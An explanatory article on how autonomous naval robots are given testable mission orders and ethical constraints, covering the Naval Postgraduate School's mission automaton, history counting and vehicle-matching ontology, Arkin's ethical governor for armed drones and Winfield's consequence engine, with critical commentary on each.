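# Simulation, testing and certification of autonomous robots: the evidence needed before a robot may act at a distance

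## What does it take to answer for a robot that is out of reach?

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses among actions and moves without a person directing each step. Navies, scientists and companies use such robots to map the seabed, look for mines and inspect cables and pipelines, often where radio signals cannot reach them. The operator is the person who gives the robot its task and answers for the result; in military use this is often the commander. A robot acts at a distance when its operator cannot see it, or cannot count on reaching it in time to intervene. The operator therefore controls it largely through decisions made before launch, and simulation, field testing and certification are the main ways to gather evidence for those decisions.

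Suppose a naval officer launches an underwater robot to search a stretch of seabed. The robot carries mission orders, which are its written tasks, limits and fallback actions. Its tasks are to search area A, take an environmental sample there, search area B, meet a second vehicle in area C and go to the recovery point. The orders also contain ethical constraints, which are conditions that must hold during a task for legal, moral or safety reasons. One constraint requires the robot to stay 1,000 metres to the side of any shipping lane or at least 20 metres deep. Some hours out, the link to the ship fails. The officer remains responsible for what the robot does, but can no longer correct a mistake and may never learn of one, because if the robot sinks, its logs are usually lost.

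In a partly similar case in September 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had captured a US underwater robot at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. A Pentagon spokesperson replied that the robot had been surveying regional waters and had "malfunctioned more than a day ago" (Ali and Brock, 2026, *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*). Iranian state media identified it as a Dive-LD, a 5.8-metre vehicle that the American firm Anduril builds to run by itself for up to ten days. According to Naval Today's *Iran captured a Dive-LD* (2026), nobody has independently established how Iran obtained it. The Pentagon also said that the robot carried no classified sonar or radar. If so, somebody's choice before launch about what to put on board did the most to limit the damage.

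### The robot as a subordinate

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, have worked on underwater robots since the early 1990s. Four of them, Don Brutzman, Curtis Blais, Duane Davis and Robert McGhee, set out what an officer in this position would need in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (*IEEE Journal of Oceanic Engineering*, 2018). They argue that thorough simulation, testing and certification of a robot's responses are "necessary to build human authority and trust" when people direct robots at a distance. Testing comes last in their scheme, after precise orders in a fixed vocabulary, constraints that still apply when communications drop out, and a logical check that the orders contain no contradiction.

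This scheme tests how a robot responds to events such as a ship appearing ahead, a sample bottle jamming or the navigation error growing too large. An observer can trigger and record these responses repeatedly, which is not possible with good intentions. The group rejects the idea that an ethical robot must first have some morality-based artificial intelligence that nobody has demonstrated. A robot does what its programmers and operators told it to do, which may differ from what they thought they told it or meant to tell it.

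Testing is necessary for an officer to have good grounds for launching a robot, although an officer can launch an untested one. Brutzman and colleagues base this claim mainly on naval practice. The claim does not imply that a robot that passes its tests is fit to launch.

Naval commanders have always had to answer for ships and crews with which they had little or no contact, and they do so without a theory of machine ethics. The group finds three grounds for a commander's confidence in a distant unit. First, the unit has trained and qualified for the kind of task it is to perform. Second, it acknowledges its orders or replies that it cannot carry them out, so the commander knows that they arrived and whether the unit can follow them. Third, it can judge whether the task is going well, whether it has succeeded or failed, and whether the limits on it still hold. The search robot would need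 a counterpart to each. Someone must have shown that it can search, it must signal that it accepts or rejects the mission before it leaves, and it must detect for itself if the search of area A has failed or if it is drifting towards the shipping lane.

*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School project summary, concludes that naval officers must keep supervisory control of unmanned systems even if direct communications fail. This requirement makes sense if control can take the form of orders written in advance, with limits that the robot checks as it goes. A captain controls the crew of a detached boat in much the same way.

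The analogy holds fairly well for qualification, which is in one respect easier for robots than for people, because engineers can run the same software through the same situation thousands of times. It holds poorly for acknowledgement. When a sailor repeats an order back, the captain learns something about whether the sailor has understood its purpose, whereas a robot's acknowledgement shows only that the message arrived intact and that its tasks are on the list of those the robot can do. Judging its own status is harder still for a robot, because a fault that ruins a sensor may also remove the only means of detecting that fault.

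The group builds its method around a further difference between a robot and a human crew. A crew that meets something unexpected can ask for guidance or use its judgement, but a robot out of contact can do neither reliably. Its orders must therefore state in advance what happens when each task fails. If the search robot cannot collect its sample, its orders are to go straight to the recovery point. Writing such orders in a form that a computer can check is a separate subject. For the officer, having to plan for failures in advance means that much of the thinking a trusted subordinate would do at sea has to be done ashore.

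### Conditions for taking responsibility

From the analogy the group derives three requirements that must all hold before an operator can reasonably accept responsibility for a robot's conduct.

The officer operating the robot must fully understand the mission definition. That means being able to follow the mission from each task to the next, whether the task succeeds or fails, and being sure that the mission proceeds as intended in all foreseeable circumstances. For a mission of five tasks, the officer can do this on paper by tracing every route and asking at each point what the robot would do next.

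The meaning of the mission must not change between approval and execution. Suppose the officer approves a chart that says "at least 20 metres", meaning depth below the surface, and a separate program converts this text into commands for the vehicle. If the program's author took it to mean height above the seabed, the robot will carry out a mission that nobody approved, even though nothing has malfunctioned. The group therefore wants the approved definition to be in a form that the vehicle can use without further translation.

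The mission must also consist entirely of behaviours that people already have reason to trust that particular vehicle to perform. Testers can examine behaviours such as searching a rectangle, holding a depth and going to a position one at a time. People must also have reason to trust the robot to recognise when it cannot complete a task or is about to break a constraint. This requirement makes the evidence manageable, because testers need not gather all of it again for each new mission. However, two behaviours that work well separately may interfere with each other, so someone still has to test them in combination. For example, a robot that swerves to avoid a trawler may lose the navigational accuracy it needs to keep its distance from the shipping lane.

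These requirements rest on the view that an operator can fairly answer for outcomes he or she could have foreseen and prevented, while the manufacturer or programmer is responsible for the design if a supposedly sound behaviour turns out to be defective. Yet the group also holds that whoever deploys a robot capable of lethal action is liable for what it then does, even if nobody foresaw it. These positions conflict in the hardest case, when a well-tested robot meets a situation outside its tests, because the officer who launched it would be excused under the first but liable under the second. Military practice leans towards the second, stricter rule, which gives whoever signs the launch order a strong reason to demand evidence first, but is fair only if that person could have obtained the evidence.

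Some critics think that no such arrangement can work for weapons. Rob Sparrow, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, has argued that the military use of lethal robots is inherently unethical because nobody can hold a robot accountable. The roboticist Ronald Arkin agrees that robots cannot bear blame, but concludes that if a machine makes lethal decisions more reliably than a person, it is unethical not to use it. The Monterey group always places the blame on people. This is a reasonable reply to Sparrow, but only when someone understood the orders and had good reason to trust the behaviours.

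### What the words mean

Robot testers use several terms that are easily confused. *Verification* means checking that a system meets its written specification. For the search robot, testers would run it past a shipping lane many times and measure whether it ever came within 1,000 metres of the lane while shallower than 20 metres. *Validation* means checking that the specification, the model or the system suits its real purpose. The 20-metre limit would fail this check for a lane used by the largest laden tankers, which draw more than 20 metres of water. A robot at a depth of exactly 20 metres beneath that lane would meet its specification, but a hull could still hit it. Verification would not expose the mistake, because it checks whether the robot obeys the limit, not whether the limit is safe.

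A *scenario* is a defined situation, with details that can be varied, in which testers examine how the robot responds. For example, a trawler closes from astern at eight knots while the robot is at the surface taking a satellite fix in a two-knot current. "A ship approaches" would be too vague. Testers can change the speed, angle and current to create a family of scenarios. In a *simulation campaign*, they run many scenarios on a computer, with the pass criteria fixed beforehand. In a *field test*, they put the physical robot into a real or staged environment.

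The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions, such as place, weather and traffic, in which a system is approved to work. It is different from a list of capabilities. The limits Anduril gives for the Dive-LD, ten days and 6,000 metres, describe what the machine can endure. A design domain for a survey near Hormuz would also have to cover the currents, the density of tankers and the presence of armed boats whose crews might try to seize the vehicle.

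*Certification* is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. A manufacturer's own assurance is therefore not a certificate, and a certificate for surveying open water does not cover harbours. *Qualification* is narrower and approves a particular robot for a particular kind of task, as a navy qualifies a sailor to stand a particular watch. If two search robots share a certified design but one has a badly calibrated compass, only the other should qualify.

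Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, propose that robots should have something like the "qualification cards" on which naval personnel record the skills they have demonstrated, with four levels. A robot at the basic level may help to recover a sailor who has fallen overboard, in close coordination with the commander. At the intermediate level it may do lifesaving work far away, such as finding and following a drifting lifeboat. The advanced level adds lethal force and long missions, such as deterring pirates. The top level is for settings in which an enemy is actively trying to deceive the robot, and there a human must authorise any lethal force. The intermediate level adds no weapons to the basic one, so working further from the commander is enough to require a higher qualification.

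The report's central research question is whether qualified robots can correctly follow human orders, and it concludes that they can. It argues that people can check well-structured orders for form and meaning, and so be confident that a robot will do what they tell it and not do what they forbid. But these checks only show that the orders are sound. Whether the robot then carries them out depends on whether it is qualified, and the report recommends that the Navy set up a process for qualifying robots, which was still a proposal in 2020.

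### Trust, trustworthiness and authority

The 2018 claim is that testing builds "authority and trust", both of which differ from trustworthiness. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the robot, while trustworthiness is how far the robot deserves that reliance. Authority is the right to command the robot, together with the duty to answer for what it does.

Whether a robot is trustworthy, whether people trust it, and who has the authority to launch it are separate questions. For example, a ship might carry two search robots. The older one has a hairline crack in its sonar housing that nobody has noticed. A technician who has seen it return from thirty surveys trusts it for any job but has no authority to launch it. The captain has that authority and will answer for the result, but she doesn't trust the robot. The newer robot is in perfect order and so is trustworthy, but nobody aboard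 may launch it because its transfer papers have not arrived, and nobody trusts it because of stories they have heard about an early trial.

Tests measure a robot's trustworthiness, and improve it when engineers fix the faults the tests reveal. Their effect on people's trust depends on who learns the results and how they interpret them, which has to be studied through experiments with people. *This is my robot* (Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues, 2020) points out that autonomous systems are effective only when users trust them enough to use them. Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, expects simulations and exercises to be the key to operators' trust in the service's new uncrewed combat aircraft, as Stassis (2026) reported in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*. But easy exercises may lead operators to trust aircraft that aren't trustworthy.

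Authority differs from the rest because no test can confer it. A navy gives an officer authority by appointment, before the officer has seen any results. Testing can let the officer foresee what the robot will do, and so exercise that authority responsibly, which is the most plausible reading of the phrase "build human authority". Authority can also fail when everything else is in order. When an American carrier strike group first sailed with an uncrewed surface vessel, in October 2026, Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raised the question of what happens to such vessels if the ship controlling them is lost. Even if the vessels worked perfectly and every sailor in the group had confidence in them, somebody would still have to have decided beforehand who commands them next.

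## How can ethical limits be written so that they can be tested?

Testers can check an ethical limit only if there is a definite answer, throughout the mission, to whether the robot is keeping to it. "Stay at least 1,000 metres from any vessel you detect" meets this condition if the robot can detect vessels and measure their distance, but "keep well clear of shipping" is too vague. The method in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) requires each constraint to reduce to a single true or false, which may come from a human supervisor, a simulation or the robot's own sensors. The Naval Postgraduate School group attaches these constraints to a mission with a fixed number of tasks and a planned response to each way a task can end, so that somebody can go through every course the mission might take before the robot leaves.

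### Tasks and limits

The group writes missions in Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), a vocabulary close to the orders that naval crews already use. Its lower level consists of helm orders such as "come right to course 090". At the higher level, an officer composes a mission from twelve kinds of goal, including search, patrol, rendezvous, sample the environment and attack. A search goal has labelled fields for the area, the depth and the required chance of finding a target. In one example, the robot must search a rectangle of 500 by 3,000 metres, at least 25 metres down, with a 0.8 probability of detection. The officer defines success, and the robot's software chooses the route. AVCL uses XML, a standard text format for labelled data, so a program can reject an order with a missing field or a misspelt goal, but this check does not show whether the order makes sense.

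The group's standard example is the search robot's mission, with its five tasks numbered in order from Goal 1, the search of area A, to Goal 5, the return to the recovery point. Davis, Brutzman and colleagues (2016), in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robotic Vehicles*, attach seven constraints to it:

| Constraint | Applies to |
|---|---|
| Navigational accuracy stays within acceptable limits | Whole mission |
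| All safety equipment works | Whole mission |
| All mission systems work | Goals 1 to 3 |
| The robot stays 1,000 m to the side of shipping lanes, or at least 20 m deep | Goals 1 to 4 |
| The robot can detect surface vessels within 5,000 m | Whole mission |
| The robot stays at least 1,000 m from any surface vessel it detects | Goals 1 to 4 |
| The robot stays at least 20 m deep | Goal 5 |

The group keeps these constraints separate from mission success, because a robot can search area A thoroughly and still cross in front of a ferry while doing so.

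Once the limits are written as numbers, people can find mistakes in them. "Acceptable" navigational accuracy still needs a figure. If the second vehicle waits on the surface, the robot must both meet it and stay 1,000 metres away. If Goal 5 includes surfacing for pick-up, the robot cannot finish it without breaking the 20-metre limit. The two distances for surface vessels may also conflict. Suppose a robot that can travel at 3 knots detects a ship 5,000 metres away, heading straight for it at 20 knots. Whatever course the robot chooses, the ship will pass within 750 metres of it (5,000 × 3/20), which breaks the 1,000-metre limit. Diving would make the encounter harmless, but the limit as written makes no exception for depth.

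Limits that sailors already express as positions and clock times are far easier to write in AVCL than limits that require interpretation. Davis and colleagues report that in 2016 AVCL could express, and the group's simulator could test, closed areas, depth zones, time windows and navigational accuracy. Neither could yet handle a judgement about whether another vessel has hostile intent, or the collision regulations, which would need a model of what the robot senses and software to apply the rules to it.

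### Three ways for a goal to end

The robot's software has three levels, which the group modelled on the crew of a submarine. The lowest level controls the rudder and motors, as junior sailors do. The middle level carries out behaviours such as searching an area, as the officers on watch do. The top level chooses the next goal, as the captain does, without using measurements or a clock. It starts a goal, waits, and receives one word describing the outcome.

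At first that word was either "success" or "failure". In 2013 the group still treated a breach of a constraint as a failure of the task, but suggested giving it a separate ending, and later did so. The robot now ends a goal when it is about to break a constraint, and its orders contain a separate next step for that case. In Goal 1, for example, if the robot searches area A without success, it goes on to area B. If it has to stop because continuing would break a constraint, it skips both the sample and the other search and goes directly to the rendezvous in area C.

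The third ending has since become broader. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) also uses it when a goal runs out of time or when the robot cannot tell whether it has succeeded. By 2020 the group was calling it an "exception". A broad third ending keeps missions simple, but it weakens one of the original reasons for having it, which was to let investigators trace whether the robot had respected its legal limits. They cannot tell this from a log that records only "exception". The group has also treated a time-out as an ordinary failure, and this choice changes the robot's route in the search mission. If the robot takes too long over area A, it goes to area B if a time-out is a failure and to area C if it is an exception. The officer therefore needs a definition of each ending as well as a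 list of goals.

### The Mission Execution Automaton

The group calls a mission in this form a Mission Execution Automaton. An automaton, in mathematics, is a machine that is always in one of a set of states and moves between them by fixed rules. The formal definition is

M = (Q, Γᵢ, Γᵣ, b, δ, γ, q₀, F)

and the symbols have these meanings:

- Q is the finite set of states. The search mission has seven, one for each goal plus "complete" and "abort".
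- Γᵢ is the set of commands that the top level can give, such as "search area A". The *i* stands for input, because the commands are inputs to the level below.
- Γᵣ is the finite set of responses that can come back, here success, failure and constraint.
- b is a blank command in Γᵢ. It starts no behaviour, so no response can follow and the automaton halts.
- δ is the rule for choosing the next state, written δ: (Q \ F) × Γᵣ → Q. It takes any state that is not final, together with a response, and gives a new state. For example, δ(Goal 1, failure) = Goal 3.
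- γ is the rule that gives each state its command, written γ: Q → Γᵢ. For example, γ(Goal 1) = "search area A".
- q₀ is the starting state, Goal 1.
- F is the set of final states, "complete" and "abort".

The group adds a set C of constraints and a rule τ that selects the ones that apply in each state. In the search mission, τ selects six constraints for Goal 1 and four for Goal 5. The commands then pass these constraints to the middle level, which has to monitor them.

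Most of the safety value comes from the transition function δ, which has exactly one entry for each combination of goal and response. The robot therefore always has exactly one next step, however a goal ends.

The group emphasises that its automaton generalises the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by replacing the tape that the machine reads and writes with any outside agent that can answer in a fixed vocabulary. This generality does not help with testing. People can check the group's recommended top level completely because it has no tape and no loops, which makes it much weaker than a Turing machine. The interchangeable agent is more useful. The top level receives the same three words whether a robot sends them or a person types them, so an officer can play the part of the robot and rehearse the mission at a desk.

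### Counting the histories

A history is one complete course of the mission, from launch to a final state, including how each goal along the way ended. Histories are easiest to count backwards from the last goal. With two endings per goal, two histories start from Goal 5, because the robot either gets home or does not. Both endings of Goal 4 lead to Goal 5, so 4 histories start from Goal 4. Both endings of Goal 3 lead to Goal 4, so 8 start from Goal 3. From Goal 2, success leads to Goal 3 with its 8 histories and failure to Goal 5 with its 2, which makes 10. From Goal 1, success leads to Goal 2 with its 10 histories and failure to Goal 3 with its 8, for a total of 18.

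With three endings, δ has 5 × 3 = 15 entries, or transitions. In the runs that the group has printed, a constraint ending takes the robot from Goal 1 to Goal 4, from Goal 4 to Goal 5, and from Goal 5 to "abort". If in Goals 2 and 3 it leads where failure leads, the mission has 69 histories:

| Goal | After success | After failure | After constraint | Histories from here, two endings | Histories from here, three endings |
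|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 33 + 27 + 9 = 69 |
| 2. Sample area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 27 + 3 + 3 = 33 |
| 3. Search area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 3 × 9 = 27 |
| 4. Meet vehicle in area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| 5. Return | Complete | Abort | Abort | 2 | 3 |

Of the 69 histories, 23 end in "complete" and 46 in "abort". These counts don't measure how likely each outcome is. A mission still ends in "complete" if the robot fails at both searches and the rendezvous but gets home.

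Longer missions soon have too many possible histories for a person to read. In a chain of ten goals, where all three endings of each goal lead to the next, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 histories. At a minute each, a person working forty hours a week would need almost 25 weeks to read them, although a computer could list them in moments. The same chain has only 30 transitions, and because the automaton keeps no record of how it reached a goal, an officer who approves those 30 has in effect approved all 59,049 histories. But steps that look sensible individually can be unwise in combination, such as a long passage to area C after two slow searches have drained the battery, so a person or a program still has to check whole histories.

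*An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking* (Brutzman, McGhee and Davis, 2012) describes such checks, carried out by hand on simpler versions of the search mission. A person answered the controller's questions in every possible way. The first version had three yes-or-no questions but only six possible cases, rather than eight, because the robot never tries to take a sample after failing to search area A. During the rehearsal, the researchers began to doubt the orders themselves, which sent the robot home if it failed to get a sample and had it carry on if it succeeded, even though the purpose seemed to be to obtain one. They concluded that only a higher authority could explain why. Checking every case had helped with validation as well as verification.

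In the second version, the controller checked before each goal whether ethical execution was possible. That made eight questions and 256 conceivable sets of answers, but the researchers found that only 19 could occur. They examined all 19 and agreed that the orders incorporated the constraints correctly. However, the printed orders allow only 18. Under both the plain-language constraint and the program, a robot that cannot search area A ethically should go to Goal 4, the rendezvous. In the printed record of the first run, it goes to search area B instead, and including that branch brings the count to 19. The record may come from an earlier version of the program. Even so, three experts reviewed every case of a five-goal mission and missed the mismatch, and the 2013 paper reprints the same record beside the constraint it contradicts. A program that compared each step of the record with δ would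 have found the error immediately, so exhaustive checking, though valuable, should not be left to people alone.

All these counts depend on having no loops. If a failed rendezvous sent the robot back to area B, it could repeat the same steps any number of times. Nobody could list every history, and nothing in the orders would guarantee that the mission ended. The group therefore bans loops at the top level, along with goals that the robot can never reach and unfinished states with no way out. The middle level handles the repetition that a search needs. A robot exploring uncharted ground moves to a new patch, looks, backs out of dead ends and tries again. A clock stops any behaviour that runs too long and reports a failure to the top level.

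The ban is stricter than it needs to be, since a cap on the number of repetitions also keeps the list finite. Allowing the robot to return to area B at most twice after a failed rendezvous raises the total from 69 histories to 741, which a computer can easily check, though a person would find it tedious. By 2020 the group had moved in this direction, and Brutzman and colleagues used loops in missions such as tracking a lifeboat. They require stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of attempts, a deadline or low power, and they add points at which a human must decide. But they left it to future work to express all of these conditions precisely in AVCL. If a stopping condition is not in the orders, a check of the orders cannot confirm that a looping mission will end.

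### Matching the mission to the vehicle

A vehicle may be unable to carry out a mission even if the mission's graph has no errors. To detect this before launch, the group built a Mission Execution Ontology. An ontology is a list of kinds of things and the relations they can have, written in a formal logic so that a program called a reasoner can draw conclusions from it. This one covers missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, including the features of each vehicle and the requirements of each goal. Its structural rules require, for example, that a mission start with exactly one goal and that a constraint on the whole mission apply to every goal in it.

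Two rules decide whether a vehicle V may take a mission M:

- For every goal G in M, V must have the capability to perform G.
- For every constraint C on M, V must be able to identify when it is about to break C.

A vehicle has the capability for a goal if its features meet all the goal's requirements. It can identify a constraint if one of its features can test that constraint. Suppose the search robot can detect surface vessels only with sonar. Without sonar, it might still follow its search pattern and collect its sample, but the rule about constraints would bar it from the mission. This rule is the more valuable of the two because it keeps ashore a robot that could do the job but could not detect when it had to stop.

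The group found the rules harder to enforce than to state. It wrote the ontology in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard for describing data on the web, which does not easily express "for every" in the way these rules need. OWL can express the statement "if a vehicle can perform a mission, it can identify every constraint on that mission", but a reasoner draws conclusions from such a statement without requiring evidence. If a planner enters the search robot as able to perform the mission and leaves out the sonar, the reasoner will still conclude that the robot can identify vessels. OWL also treats a missing fact as unknown, not false, so a missing sensor does not by itself produce a warning. The group described the correct form of these rules as work in progress, and it left ordinary software to check that no goal follows itself.

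The project's later work includes database-style queries over each mission. These suit the purpose better, because a query can list the constraints for which the vehicle has no sensor. A computer can therefore make the check that the group wants, but an officer should ask which program makes it, because a statement that the ontology contains no contradiction is not enough.

### What a complete check leaves unproved

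Checking every history shows how the robot will respond to reports about the world, but those reports may be wrong. For example, the sonar might miss a fishing boat drifting with its engine off, 300 metres from the robot. The robot would finish its pattern, and the middle level would report success. The officer approved this history along with the other 68, and the top level would have done what it should, but the robot would still have broken its 1,000-metre limit.

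The group accepts that nobody can prove its middle-level behaviours correct by testing every case. A search routine may meet any arrangement of obstacles, so testers can show only that each branch of its program works. The group thinks this is less serious than it sounds, because the orders already contain a next step for when a behaviour fails. That reasoning holds when the behaviour reports its failure, but not when the robot mistakenly reports success or notices a constraint too late to keep to it, as with the ship approaching at 20 knots.

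The ontology doesn't close this gap either. Someone enters "this sonar can test the distance to surface vessels" as a plain fact, with no range, sea state or error rate. The sonar may fit that description in a calm bay but not in a busy strait. Simulation and field trials are needed to measure how often it fails and in what conditions.

In the formal definition, the automaton gives no further commands once it reaches a final state such as "abort", but a robot at sea may then float up into a shipping lane or sink into a protected reef. In a 2019 Naval Postgraduate School mission, in which a drone helps to recover a sailor who has fallen overboard, the corresponding state is "Halt and await further orders". This is reasonable beside a ship, but a robot without a link might wait until its batteries ran out. Two-thirds of the search mission's histories end in "abort", so what the vehicle does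 next should be tested as thoroughly as any goal.

### The case against reasoning at the top level

The group wants no artificial intelligence at the level that chooses the next goal. Its first vehicle, Phoenix, used it there. A program tried to prove from a set of rules and facts that all the goals could be met, and the robot carried out the mission as a by-product of the proof. All of Phoenix's missions in the water succeeded, but the group objects that nobody could have shown beforehand that they would.

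Part of its argument comes from mathematical logic. Rules and facts act as axioms, the starting assumptions of a proof. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no set of axioms is complete even for ordinary arithmetic. The group concludes that, in general, nobody can prove that the rules for a mission are complete, and that a contradiction in them makes the robot's behaviour unpredictable and impossible to test. Reasoning from general principles is therefore unfit for controlling a robot that might kill, and it makes human responsibility unrealistic.

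Gödel's theorem cannot support this conclusion. It shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for the arithmetic of whole numbers leaves some true statements unprovable. Choosing among five goals under seven constraints does not require such a set. Even where the theorem applies, it means only that a reasoner will sometimes fail to prove something true. A robot with this weakness might overlook a permitted route and stay at home, which is inconvenient but seldom dangerous. A contradiction is a different and much worse defect, because in standard logic every statement follows from it, including the statement that a forbidden act is allowed. However, a computer can search a small, finite set of rules for contradictions.

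The group's better argument is that full predicate logic, which allows statements about "all" and "some" things, is undecidable. This means no program can determine, for every statement, whether it follows from given assumptions. The group therefore recommends that the top level use only finite-state machines and the simpler logic of whole statements joined by "and", "or" and "not".

Engineers have other ways to avoid undecidability, and the group already uses one. Its ontology rests on description logics, restricted forms of predicate logic designed so that a reasoner always reaches an answer. If a mission involves a fixed number of vehicles, areas and goals, a rule about "all" of them can be checked by going through a list. A model checker, which explores every reachable state of a finite model, can then examine a rule-based controller much as it would the search mission's graph. There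 may be too many states to explore in practice, and a reasoner that always finishes may still take too long. These are reasons to keep a controller small, but they do not rule out inference. The group wrote its fully testable controller in Prolog, the logic language it had used for Phoenix, so the programming language is not the problem either.

The group's argument about the officer is more persuasive. A person can learn the 15 transitions of the search mission and reasonably answer for them, but cannot do so for thousands of inferences that a robot will make at sea. Nor can anyone foresee how a system trained on examples will interpret a scene unlike any of them. This is an argument against letting the robot improvise its orders after launch. It is a much weaker argument against letting a planning program draft the orders ashore, if the result is a fixed graph that the officer and a checker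 can go through before approving it.

The group allows artificial intelligence in the middle level, even in experimental form, because every behaviour must still end in one of the three planned ways. But the middle level also decides whether a faint echo is a boat, and so whether the robot must keep 1,000 metres away. Banning learned software at the top level stops it from choosing the next goal, but that choice still depends on answers that learned software may supply from the middle level.

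### Obeying limits and acting well

A robot could keep to all seven constraints and still behave badly. Suppose it passes a life raft with people aboard. The master of a ship would have a duty to help. But none of the constraints concerns people in distress, so the robot treats the raft as a surface vessel, stays 1,000 metres away and continues its search.

Davis and colleagues would reply that people, not the robot, are responsible for choosing the ethical constraints that "inform the mission plan". An officer who thinks of life rafts can add a constraint that ends the current goal when the robot detects a raft, and a next step in which it surfaces and calls for help. If the officer does not think of them, the robot will continue past them. The method can show that a robot follows the ethical judgement of the people who wrote its orders, but not whether that judgement is good. A written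 list of constraints does at least let other people criticise it before launch.

Constraints can also make things worse. A robot following a drifting lifeboat might have to end its task because some of its own safety equipment has failed, even though a person would probably accept the risk and stay. In a case from the group's 2013 paper, an enemy submarine flees into a protected marine reserve. The robot may abandon the pursuit or refer the decision to its commander, but if it is out of contact, it can only abandon the pursuit. A constraint ending is mainly a way to stop, and the method assumes that the people writing the orders have worked out when stopping is less harmful.

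The requirement for a true-or-false answer excludes some of the most important rules of war, such as proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that its considerations are vague and hard to quantify. They rely partly on the setting, since there are few civilians under water, and add that telling friend from foe is much simpler at sea than on land. This is fair for a survey of the seabed but less convincing for armed missions. The group's own hardest scenario involves an enemy who makes a hospital ship emit a warship's radio signals.

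The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots* has the long-term aim of showing that no technological limitation prevents people from placing on robots the same kind of ethical constraints that already apply to humans. The method comes close to achieving this for distances, depths, closed areas and deadlines. Rules on proportionality and hostile intent are different because people must use judgement to apply them at the moment of acting. A navy can keep a person in the decision, or replace the rule with a cruder one that errs towards doing nothing. Otherwise it would need a robot that makes the judgement itself, which testers could not examine by listing its histories.

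## Can a robot that makes its own ethical choices be tested?

A robot that follows mission orders with fixed branches has nothing to weigh up. Other robots judge a possible action shortly before taking it, and nobody can list in advance every situation in which they will do so. Testers can still examine this judgement if a separate component makes it, using a few well-defined inputs and producing a definite output. They can feed that component many combinations of inputs, sometimes all of them, and compare the results with what people wanted. The roboticists Ronald Arkin and Alan Winfield each led the design of such a component. Robots directed by language models often lack one, so testers have to sample their behaviour.

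### A governor for armed drones

Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an "ethical governor" for armed drones, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. Its inputs are the proposed action, the drone's sensor readings, intelligence from outside sources and a set of written constraints. If the proposed action involves lethal force, the governor either allows or suppresses it.

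A constraint is either a prohibition, which defines when the drone must not fire, or an obligation, which defines when it must. The laws of war go into a long-term store, which nobody can change without two-key permission, and the rules of engagement for a single mission go into a short-term one. Each constraint has a text for human readers and a logical condition for the program. For the ban on attacking cultural property, the condition is that the drone has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

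The governor first converts sensor readings and map data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone". It goes no further unless the drone's certainty about the target reaches a threshold that people set before the mission. It then permits an attack only if

(no prohibition is true) and (at least one obligation is true).

A drone with no orders either way therefore does not fire. This part of the design suits exhaustive testing. Twenty true-or-false statements make 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and a computer can run the governor on all of them to check whether it ever permits an attack near a hospital.

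An attack that passes both checks must also be proportionate. The governor uses a table that sets the maximum harm to civilians and buildings for each level of a target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. The table allows no harm at level 1, low harm at level 2, medium at 3 and 4, and high at 5. The group made these values up for the prototype.

The group demonstrated the governor in a simulator. The drone's other software proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. Because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, the governor suppressed the attack. In another, the drone had an obligation to attack convoys, and a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor searched for a point from which to release a 500-pound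 bomb and rejected those that would damage either building. It found one that would spare both but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permitted the attack.

The targets had a military necessity of 2, so this result depends on someone's decision to count the deaths of a taxi's occupants as low damage. It also depends on the order of the search. The program starts with the most effective weapon and tries a smaller one only if it finds no acceptable release point. The drone also carried Hellfire missiles. In the group's example figures, these endangered bystanders within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb, but had only a 20% chance of destroying a small convoy, compared with 90%. The program never compared the two weapons because it had already found an acceptable release point for the bomb. Testers could confirm that the program behaves this way every time, but officers and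 lawyers would have to examine the table and the search order to find the ethical decision.

The scenarios show that the logic works when its inputs are correct. Arkin's group assumed, without testing it, that a drone would one day be able to tell soldiers from civilians accurately enough. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers get little or no feedback after handing in such a project, so it was unclear whether the US Defense Department meant to use the design.

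### Simulating the consequences

Arkin's governor mainly compares an action with rules. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, instead gave a real robot a simulator with which to predict what would follow from each action open to it. They call this a consequence engine. In their example, a person is walking towards a hole and the robot can do four things. The engine scores each predicted outcome as 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole:

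| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls |

If every action leaves the human equally safe, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that harms the human least. In this case it moves ahead right and bumps into her, which a simple ban on collisions would have prevented.

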